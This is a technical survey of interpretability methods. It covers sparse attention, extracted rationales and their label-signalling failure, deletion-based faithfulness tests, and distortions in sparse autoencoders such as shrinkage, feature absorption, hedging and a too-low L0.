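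The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is above zero. Sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016, chooses the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and lie closest to the scores in squared distance. The solution is

weight = max(score − τ, 0)

with τ set so that the weights sum to 1. Take scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Keeping all three words would require τ = (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3, which would make the third weight negative. The third word therefore drops out, and the other two need τ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4.

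| Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |

Sparsemax applies the lasso's soft thresholding with a threshold that depends on the scores, so it can't reverse the ranking for a given set of scores. But training with sparsemax changes the scores and internal states that a model learns, which can change the ranking.

A variant called sparsegen adjusts the amount of sparsity with a parameter λ, which must be below 1. It is equivalent to dividing the scores by 1 − λ and then applying sparsemax. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and any λ from 0.8 up puts all the weight on the first word. A negative λ spreads the weight out, so at λ = −1 all three words have nonzero weights of 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07.

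### Whether attention ranks the right words

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used sparsegen to test the common belief that sparser attention makes a better explanation. They trained small classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a two-layer Transformer, on two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST) and one set of newsgroup posts. For each text, they compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's importance to the output, the size of the gradient and the change in the prediction after removing the word (leave-one-out).

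On IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and word importance fell as λ increased. It fell most for the Transformer, whose correlation with gradient importance was 0.67 under softmax and 0.44 under sparsemax. The full results are more mixed. For the LSTM on SST, the same correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Across both models, all three datasets and both importance measures, sparsemax had a lower correlation than softmax in seven of twelve comparisons and a higher one in five, and three of the twelve differences were only 0.01. Neither measure is a ground truth, as the planted-word experiments showed for gradients. The study is good evidence that sparsity doesn't reliably improve the ranking, and weaker evidence that it makes the ranking worse.

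Sparse attention can misrank words mainly because it applies to internal states that already mix information from many words. Suppose a text contains "not very good" and the state at "good" draws 50% of its content from "not", 30% from "good" and 20% from "very". If sparse attention puts all its weight on that state, the ranking puts "good" first and ties the other two words at zero, although "not" contributed the most.

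Meister and colleagues measured this mixing with normalised entropy, which is 0 if a single word determines a state and 1 if all words influence it equally. Their averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Entropy was slightly lower under sparsemax in five of six cases, which gives little support to their suspicion that sparse attention might encourage more mixing.

The weights ranked the states much more accurately. For the LSTM, the correlation between attention and the gradient importance of the states rose from about 0.8 under softmax to about 0.98 under sparsemax. Part of this increase is automatic, since a state with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum and so has no importance. But a ranking that is accurate for internal states can still be misleading about the words at the same positions.

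Another of their experiments suggests that training can move information between positions. They pushed a model's attention as far as possible from its original pattern. Accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they froze the rest of the LSTM, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained the whole model with the same objective, presumably because the encoder had moved the useful information to the positions that now received the attention.

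Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparse attention concentrates importance on fewer input words, but their result is unclear. They write that the entropy of word importance increases with sparsity, yet the correlations they report between λ and this entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a larger λ means more sparsity, negative correlations mean that entropy decreases as sparsity increases. Either the signs or the written claim must be wrong, and nothing else in the paper shows which. If the correlations are right, sparse attention did narrow the set of influential words, which would weaken the paper's case.

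Applying attention directly to the inputs removes the mixing but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial tasks in which only one of nine segments determines the label. One trained model reached 100% accuracy but gave the relevant segment the highest weight only about 67% of the time. For one of the three classes, it favoured irrelevant segments, and the classifier learned to recognise that class by the unusual average this produced. They report that sparse forms of attention did better on such tasks. Sparsity alone would not rule out the error, because if attention selected an irrelevant segment only for one class, the classifier could learn to predict that class whenever it received an irrelevant segment.

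### A more favourable test

Treviso and Martins reached a more positive conclusion about sparse attention a year before Meister and colleagues. They treat an explanation as a message from an explainer to a simple classifier. The explainer selects a few words from a text, and the classifier uses only those words, without their order, to predict the original model's output. The score is the percentage of cases in which the two models' outputs match.

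With ten words from each IMDb review, random selection scored 67.3%, a gradient ranking 86.3%, softmax attention 93.1% and sparsemax attention 93.3%. Sparsemax also beat softmax on three of the other four datasets, by 1 to 4 percentage points. However, the two kinds of attention come from different trained models, and Treviso and Martins warn that scores are only comparable between explanations of the same model. When people guessed instead, using five words from each of 200 IMDb reviews, they were right 89% of the time with both kinds of attention and 73.5% with the gradient ranking.

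These results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. A list of words can be very informative about a prediction even if the model relied on other words, and Treviso and Martins describe their score as a criterion of plausibility. For example, a variant of Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlighter that marked nouns in positive reviews and punctuation in negative ones would score almost perfectly, as long as the simple classifier had learned this pattern.

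### Sparse attention after training

More recent work applies sparsity to the attention of pretrained language models. These models contain many attention heads, each with its own weights between pairs of positions, and a pair with a non-zero weight is called an edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a binary gate on every edge and penalised the expected number of open gates, which amounts to an L0 penalty. Penalising ordinary softmax weights would only have made them small, and information could still have passed through. They set a target for the prediction loss and strengthened the penalty during training whenever the model did better than the target.

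The models needed very few edges. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of them, or fewer than ten per head in a 64-token text, while its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

Draye and colleagues did test faithfulness, but for rankings of heads and edges. They ranked the heads by ablation, kept only the top ones active, much as Arora and colleagues did, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. On a task of copying a letter sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to retain 90% of the preference, and the original needed 61. Across tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer edges. The sparse model needed more heads than the original in only one case, a task about comparing years, when the team used a single ranking for all examples. They suggest that the sparse model handles different examples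 with different heads, in which case an average ranking would fit none of them well.

They did not compare attention weights with word importance, so the question from 2021 remains open for these models. Information can only move between word positions through an open gate, so fewer open gates should mean less mixing, which gives some reason for optimism. The small circuits also belong to the retrained model, and its similar loss does not show that the original GPT-2 performed the same computation in a less sparse form.

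### Extracted rationales

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced a stricter design in 2016. A selector reads the whole text, gives each word a probability of inclusion, and uses these probabilities to draw a set of words called the rationale. A predictor then classifies the text from the rationale alone. The two networks train together, and nobody has to mark the important words in advance.

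Without further constraints, the selector could just pass on the entire text. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a standard loss that controls both length and continuity:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ (number of switches)

Here s is the desired share of words to select, and a switch is any point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. In a text of 20 words with s = 10%, selecting any two words satisfies the length term. Two adjacent words in the middle cause two switches, while two separate ones cause four, so the second term favours phrases.

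The predictor receives only the selected words, but the choice of words also gives it information, and the selector makes that choice after reading the whole text. Many researchers still regard the selected words as the true basis of the prediction because the predictor receives no other words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, presents this restriction as a guarantee that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

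### Signalling the label through the choice of words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example in which the selector can work out the label by itself. It picks the first word of the text if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then always be right by checking which position is filled, whatever the word is. The rationale is as short and continuous as possible but explains nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues call such cases degeneration. Liu and colleagues show an example, which they describe as cherry-picked, where a model selected only a full stop from a beer review and correctly predicted a positive rating.

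A code like this can work with a single selected word, because choosing one word out of 100 can convey log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and a positive or negative label takes only one bit. The length penalty even favours the code. If the penalty is 0.05 per word, a genuine rationale of three words has a loss 0.10 higher than a one-word code that predicts equally well. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under a penalty that grows with the number of selected inputs selects at most one.

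Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. L2X, a method that trains a selector and predictor together, identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. To measure how much the selected pixels themselves revealed, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels. Because the pixels were hidden at random, EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from a selector's choice of which pixels to show.

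| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X is close to the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X, the paper's own method, also trains the predictor on random selections, and BASE-X is the same method with ordinary joint training.

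A selector can also omit an important input without using an arbitrary code. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which scan is informative. If troponin is abnormal, the selector shows the heart scan, and otherwise it shows the chest X-ray. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of scan, so selecting the result as well would only add to the penalty. In artificial data with an input of this kind, the jointly trained methods selected that input in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected it in every case. However, REAL-X also made more irrelevant selections, 10.7% against 1.3% for INVASE on one dataset.

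Treviso and Martins trained an explainer together with the simple classifier that receives its messages. To discourage the two from developing a private code, they banned very common words and usually hid the model's prediction from the explainer. On film reviews, people recovered the prediction from fewer than three words 97% of the time. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, the simple classifier recovered it 93.5% of the time, while people did so only 58% of the time. A private code would produce such a gap, but the experiment can't rule out other causes.

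### Attempts to prevent signalling

Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when this network does badly. A selector that picks only the first or last word now has a high loss, because all the real evidence is still among the unselected words.

Later methods tried other approaches, such as sharing one encoder between selector and predictor, but Liu and colleagues write that some of these can still fail. In one experiment, they trained a selector only to meet the length and continuity targets, so it picked about 10% of each beer review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests the fragments contained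 little evidence. But the high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, and memorisation could explain much of it.

In their second, more direct experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a second selector, the attacker, to find words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. These attacks succeeded very often against the standard design. They then trained the predictor to assign equal probability to both labels on whatever the attacker selected, and the success rate fell to around 50%.

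With this addition, the rationales overlapped more with the words people had marked as relevant in all nine settings that Liu and colleagues tried on beer reviews. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and each result came from a single random seed. This overlap measures plausibility, and they use it because they want the rationale to explain the label in the data, not a particular model's output. Prediction accuracy would have been a poor measure of rationale quality, since the standard design reached 97.5% accuracy on hotel service reviews with an F1 of only 33.5.

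The problem persists with pretrained language models. With BERT as the encoder, the best version from Liu and colleagues had F1 scores between 33 and 41. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also cites experiments in which such models produced poor rationales. As of 2025, then, some training methods reduced signalling, but none guaranteed that a given rationale was free of it.

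### Deletion tests

Deletion tests check a ranking of words against the model's own behaviour. Two of them became standard through ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the top-ranked word the probability is 0.40, and with that word alone it is 0.85. Then

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

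A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The two measures can conflict when words are redundant. If the review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing "superb" might lower the probability only to 0.88, while "superb" alone gives 0.85. Sufficiency is again 0.05, but comprehensiveness is only 0.02.

The sufficiency test for a rationale model requires an outside classifier. The model's own predictor receives only the rationale, so the model would pass automatically, even if the rationale were just a code for the label.

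A common objection is that shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on whole reviews has never processed a one-word review, so its output may change because the input is unusual rather than because an important word is missing.

### Retraining after deletion

Sara Hooker and colleagues answered this objection in 2019 with ROAR (remove and retrain). The method deletes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The shortened examples are normal inputs for the new model. Jethani and colleagues cite the ROAR finding that many gradient-based rankings were no better than random ones.

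Retraining takes a lot of compute, since testing five rankings at four levels of deletion requires twenty new models. The new model may also rely on different words than the original. If the original classifier used "superb" and ignored "wonderful", a model trained without "superb" can learn to use "wonderful" and stay accurate. ROAR would then rate "superb" as unimportant because the data contain a substitute, even though the original classifier relied on it.

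The new model can also learn from the pattern of deletions. If a ranking always removes the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones, the position of the gap reveals the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that retraining can therefore give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed inputs. This happens when the test scores a ranking by the model's accuracy on the remaining words. In tests such as ROAR, where a larger drop in accuracy means a better score, the same leak can make a good ranking look bad.

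Even without such a leak, ROAR can give a perfect score to a selection that omits an important input. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove this with three random bits a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A selector shows only a in the first case and only b in the second, so it never shows c. The remaining inputs carry no information about the label, so neither ROAR nor a complement predictor would detect the omission.

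Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" if knowing which inputs it selects gives information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs give. In this example, someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, because a is relevant half the time. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a can reach 90%, because that choice gives information about c.

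EVAL-X doesn't require retraining for each ranking, and it avoids leaks from the pattern of deletions. Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation never gets the best possible EVAL-X score. But the proof requires that explanations can be as long as necessary, and limiting their length removes the guarantee. For example, if the limit is one input, the selector that hides c scores higher than an explanation that always shows c, because c alone predicts nothing.

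A high EVAL-X score also doesn't show that the model used the selected words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested lists of ten words per film review, chosen for their statistical association with the model's predicted label. The lists used no other information from the model but still reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X.

Puli and colleagues propose an alternative, STRIPE-X, which also measures how much the selection reveals about the label once the selected values are known. This quantity is about 0.15 bits for the selector that hides c and zero for any non-encoding explanation. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. It also detected encoding in a large language model's explanations of film reviews.

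## Sparse autoencoders and the limit on active latents

A rationale model limits how many words it selects from a text, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) similarly limits how many latents are active on each token (a word or part of a word). Whoever trains the SAE sets the average number of active latents, L0, directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and indirectly through the penalty weight λ in SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

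### The usual plot and the belief behind it

Papers on new SAE designs commonly plot reconstruction quality against L0. Quality can mean the share of variance that the SAE explains, or how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Each SAE is a point, and SAEs of one design with different limits form a curve. A design counts as better than another if its curve shows better reconstruction at every L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such curves to compare Gated SAEs with the standard design.

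An SAE can do well on both L0 and reconstruction and still be of little use, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues added human ratings. A single dominant direction in the activations can also inflate a reconstruction score. People who rely only on the plot of these two measures believe that, at a given L0, better reconstruction means a better dictionary. They also see the choice of L0 as a matter of taste, because they believe a lower L0 makes each list of latents easier to read but loses some accuracy.

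In practice, a lower L0 cuts the weakest latents from each list and also changes the strength of the remaining latents, the tokens they respond to and the directions they stand for. The list at an L0 of 20 is therefore not just the top of the list at an L0 of 100, so the belief is not harmless.

### Shrinkage

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty inherit the lasso's shrinkage, so their activations are too low.

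Shrinkage does little harm to the ranking of words within a single latent. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the words on which it is most active, and subtracting the same amount from all those activations leaves the words in the same order. A person who reads only the top words therefore can't notice the shrinkage.

Comparisons between latents are less safe, because shrinkage can reverse a ranking by average activation or by ablation on a single input. Suppose two features have strengths of 3.0 and 1.2. Each unit of the first adds 1 to the model's score for the right answer, and each unit of the second adds 3, so their true effects are 3.0 and 3.6. If the penalty lowers both activations by 1, ablating the latents removes only 2.0 units of the first feature and 0.2 of the second, and the measured effects are 2.0 and 0.6. The rest of each feature stays in the model, because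 researchers normally add the reconstruction error back when they ablate a latent.

Gated SAEs were one response to shrinkage. A Gated encoder with the usual shared weights is equivalent to a single layer of JumpReLU units. Rescaling the activations after training is simpler, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this was not enough, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Shrinkage still affects tools that use an L1 penalty, including many crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers or models at once.

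### Absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. The token "lion" always starts with L, so an SAE can reconstruct it perfectly with either a separate latent for each feature or one merged latent whose direction is halfway between the two directions. The merged direction has length 1, so the merged latent needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 to reconstruct the sum of the two features.

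| Token | Separate: "starts with L" | Separate: "lion" | Merged: "starts with L" | Merged: "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Merging lowers L0 on "lion" from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 without increasing error, but it leaves the general latent inactive on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

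Gradient descent can reach the merged solution gradually. Let δ run from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully merged). On "lion", the general latent has an activation of 1 − δ, and the specific latent's direction is "lion" plus δ times "starts with L", rescaled to length 1. The total L1 cost is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The L1 penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, while reconstruction stays perfect, so nothing in the loss stops the merging halfway. Removing the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem, because in a TopK SAE merging frees one of the k active slots for another latent.

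Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial setting with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE merged them as in the table. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports activations of 1.42 for the merged latent and 0 for the general one, almost exactly the calculated values.

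The same post describes less clear-cut cases. If the strength of the general feature varies, the merged latent can't match it, because the latent's direction fixes the ratio of the two features. The general latent then makes up the difference. In one example, the general latent had an activation of 0.20 when both features had strength 1, and 0 when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears alone. With 95% co-occurrence and a light penalty, the general latent still had an activation of 0.61 on inputs with both features, but it was inactive when the penalty was four times as large.

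### How absorption changes rankings

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the token "short", although the model could spell that word. A different latent was active on variants of "short", and its direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S". Its alignment was a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so its contribution was similar.

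When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating this second latent had by far the largest effect. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating it had no significant effect. The ablation ranking therefore correctly placed this latent first, but a reader who knew it only as the "short" latent would not learn from the ranking that the model was using a general first-letter feature.

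Rankings by activation can be outright wrong. Suppose a researcher compares a set of tokens that are all "lion" with a second set in which half the tokens are other words starting with L and the rest start with other letters. The feature "starts with L" is present in 100% of the first set and 50% of the second. Under full absorption, however, the average activation of the "starts with L" latent is 0 in the first set and 0.5 in the second. A ranking by difference in activation would therefore present the latent as typical of the second set, even though the feature is more common in the first. The latent's top words would not reveal the problem, because they would all still start with L.

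These gaps become more common as the limit tightens. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, so they were rarely active on wrong words but missed many right ones. A high L0 tended to have the opposite effect. Every SAE the team tested had some absorption, and none matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled model activations.

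SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes an absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes this score as the share of a concept's cases that its main latent misses but other latents cover. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on three of ten S-words and other latents cover those three, the score is 30%. SAEs with a low L0 have higher, and therefore worse, absorption scores.

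A heavy penalty can also remove the specific latents and keep only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and calculate when it pays. In their model, each member of a family such as fruit has a direction v + αr, where v is common to the family, r is unique to the member, and α sets how different the members are. If k members are present, representing them separately costs λk under an L0 penalty and leaves no error. A single latent with direction v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

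λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four. Above the threshold, the list for a passage about apples and pears would have "fruit" at the top and would not include "apple" or "pear". If only one member is present, the SAE always uses the specific latent instead of the general one. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data of this kind, and in 12 of 16 settings the change came within one step of the predicted limit. In the other four, the SAEs kept a mixture of general and specific latents, which the formula does not cover.

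### Hedging

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature always comes with another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a distortion that requires only correlation between features. An SAE almost certainly has fewer latents than the language model has features. Ideally, each latent would represent one feature, and the remaining features would go unrepresented. But the SAE can reduce its error by adding a little of an unrepresented feature to the direction of a latent that is often active at the same time.

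Their simplest experiment used two features and a single latent. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 on a fifth of those and nowhere else. If the latent's direction is feature 1 plus r times feature 2, rescaled to length 1, then without a bias or penalty the average squared error is

[0.20 r² + 0.05 (1 − r)²] / (1 + r²)

The correct latent, with r = 0, has an error of 0.05. The error is lowest at r = 0.24, where it is 0.038. This agrees with the trained SAE, in which feature 2's share was about a quarter of feature 1's. A larger L1 penalty did not help, because the mixture doesn't make the latent active on more inputs.

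The mixture changes which words rank first. The latent's activation is 0.97 on an input with only feature 1 and 1.20 on an input with both features. If feature 1 were "animal" and feature 2 "dog", the words at the top of the latent's list would all be about dogs. A reader might label it a dog latent, although most of the inputs that activate it are not about dogs.

A trained SAE also has a bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction, which makes the direction of the mixing depend on the correlation. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 on every input with feature 1. The best bias then contains feature 2 in proportion to how often it occurs without feature 1, and the best amount to mix into the latent is

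P(feature 2 when feature 1 is present) − P(feature 2 when feature 1 is absent)

The estimate is zero for independent features. In that case, Chanin and colleagues did find a clean latent, along with a bias containing 0.2 of feature 2, which was present on 20% of inputs. The estimate is +0.1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and −0.1 with the two values swapped. The experiments showed positive and negative mixing in these cases, although a strong L1 penalty removed the positive mixing.

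Negative mixing has the opposite effect on the list of top words. An input with both features activates the latent less than an input with feature 1 alone, so the latent's top examples tend to leave out inputs with both.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones now represent, they should lose those parts. The team subtracted the movement expected along random directions. For comparison, they also trained a copy without the extra latents. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, but even the widest had some. A very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a narrow dictionary did.

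Making the dictionary wider therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs show the same conflict. They are trained so that the first few latents, then a larger group and finally the whole dictionary can each reconstruct the input on their own. A general latent near the front must therefore still fire on its special cases, even if later latents also represent them. This reduces absorption, but each small group is in effect a narrow SAE and hedges more. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions removed absorption in the toy models, but reconstruction was no longer perfect once the features overlapped. The paper did not test this method on a language model.

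### When the limit is below the true L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 causes mixing even when the SAE has a latent for every feature. They used artificial data for which they knew every feature and the average number present per input, which they call the true L0.

Their smallest model has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The team then initialized an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When the correlation was negative, these latents acquired a negative component of feature 0 instead.

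If the latents for features 1 to 4 all contain some of feature 0, all four become more active on texts with feature 0, and a researcher who compares texts with and without it will wrongly place all four near the top of the ranking. For the negative case, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative component of Harry Potter. The component is unrelated to French poetry, but it lowers the latent's activation on any text that mentions both.

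A larger model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE recovered every feature when its L0 was also 11. At an L0 of 18, it learned some mixed latents but also many correct ones. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for the most frequent features were especially bad.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE with exactly the right directions and gave it the same limit, and its error was 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error throughout the range below the true L0. On the usual plot, the correct SAE would look much worse than the wrong one, and a researcher who had found it would reject it.

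They also prove that training moves away from the correct dictionary. Suppose features i and j are both present, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but only the latent for i is active. Tilting that latent's direction towards j by a small amount ε lowers the error on this input by about 2ε·mᵢ·mⱼ, because the latent now also reconstructs a little of j. On inputs where j is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the reduction exceeds the added error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

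The proof requires only that some inputs contain more features than the limit allows. It covers TopK SAEs that have no bias and use the same directions for the encoder and decoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the proof also accounts for negative mixing, but mᵢ and mⱼ are both positive, so under these assumptions the gain always comes from a positive tilt. Adding a bias would let the proof cover negative mixing, because the gain would then depend on feature j's strength minus its share of the bias, which is negative on average for negatively correlated features.

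The damage is also hard to undo. When the team started training at an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but when they started at 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still found the correct features. Starting with too many active latents is therefore safer than starting with too few.

### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the SAE itself. In the 2025 version of their paper, they used a decoder projection score. To compute it, they projected a batch of training inputs onto every latent's direction, sorted the results from highest to lowest, and took a value far down the list. If each latent represents one feature, an input should have almost no projection onto most latents. Mixing spreads the projections out and raises the score. With about 32,000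 latents, a position near the middle of the list worked best.

The final version mainly uses a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. If two latents' unit-length directions each include a shared feature with weight 0.2, their cosine similarity is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, whereas two clean latents would have a similarity of zero. In the 50-feature model, both measures were lowest at the true L0.

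They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They checked the results independently with sparse probing, which tests how accurately a simple classifier recognises a concept from only a few latents, and averaged the accuracy over more than 100 tasks. In layer 7 of the Llama model, cosine similarity had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of the Gemma model, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that. In both cases, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, where probing accuracy also peaked.

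The agreement with probing is good evidence because the probing tasks use human labels and the cosine measure does not. But the probing results agreed with the bend in the cosine similarity curve, and in the Gemma layer the curve's minimum was at a different L0. The two measures also agreed less well at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend cosine similarity mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially low ones. They estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while most public SAEs they surveyed across models had values below 100.

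Their theoretical argument for the measure assumes that the true features are at right angles, apart from random overlap. Related features in a language model, such as the names of different months, may have similar directions, and a correct dictionary would then have a higher cosine similarity than one that left them out. Absorption also raises the measure, because every latent that absorbs "starts with L" contains the same component. A high value therefore means that latents share something, but hedging, absorption or the language model could be responsible.

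### Evidence that sparser dictionaries are easier to interpret

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues report contrary evidence in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025). They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored them with an automated test in which a language model reads a description of a latent and predicts which texts activate it. For both TopK and BatchTopK, SAEs with an L0 of 128 scored lower than those with an L0 of 32.

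The estimate in *Sparse but Wrong* implies that an L0 of 32 is much too low for this layer. Both results can still be right, because the automated test checks whether a description matches a latent's activity, and a latent with high precision and a few gaps can score very well. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short" but active on 99 other S-words, a test on a small sample of texts will probably miss the gap. The test also measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For example, a hedged "animal" latent whose strongest examples are all about dogs may get a clear description and a good score.

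Balagansky and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing between the two limits. An ordinary TopK SAE learns to reconstruct an input from exactly k latents. An SAE trained with k = 128 has not learned to reconstruct the input from only its top 32, and the team found that reconstruction got worse when they used fewer latents than in training. More latents also became nearly useless, active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

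Their method, HierarchicalTopK, makes every shorter list part of the training. For each input, it sorts the active latents by strength and computes the reconstruction from the top one, the top two and so on up to K. The loss is the average error:

loss = (1/K) × (error with top 1 + error with top 2 + … + error with top K)

A running sum gives all these reconstructions at once, so training takes about as long as usual. Computing the error at only every eighth length worked just as well.

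A single HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 matched or beat separately trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity. Its interpretability score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32. The order of its latents also has a clearer meaning, because the top ten latents are trained to give a good reconstruction by themselves. Arora and colleagues also train an order to work at every length, but they test it on the model's output. HierarchicalTopK tests only reconstruction, so a top-ranked latent may still have no effect on what the model does next.

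Under its assumptions, the proof in *Sparse but Wrong* implies that averaging over all lengths also pushes the latents away from the correct directions, even when K equals the true L0. The longest list then rewards the correct dictionary, but every shorter list is below the true L0 and rewards some mixing. In the 50-feature model, the wrong dictionary also beat the right one at reconstruction from very short lists. Balagansky and colleagues used one language model and automated scores. Experiments on synthetic data could settle the matter because the true features would be known, which they aren't in a language model.

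### Whether a language model has one correct L0

In the artificial models, the true L0 is well defined because the experimenters chose the features and decided when each was present. A language model may not have a single true L0, for several reasons.

The size of the dictionary is one factor. An SAE can only use latents for features it has learned, so a wider dictionary may need a higher L0 on the same activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments also suggest that the best L0 depends on the number of latents. An L0 of 200 for 32,768 latents therefore depends on both the SAE and the model.

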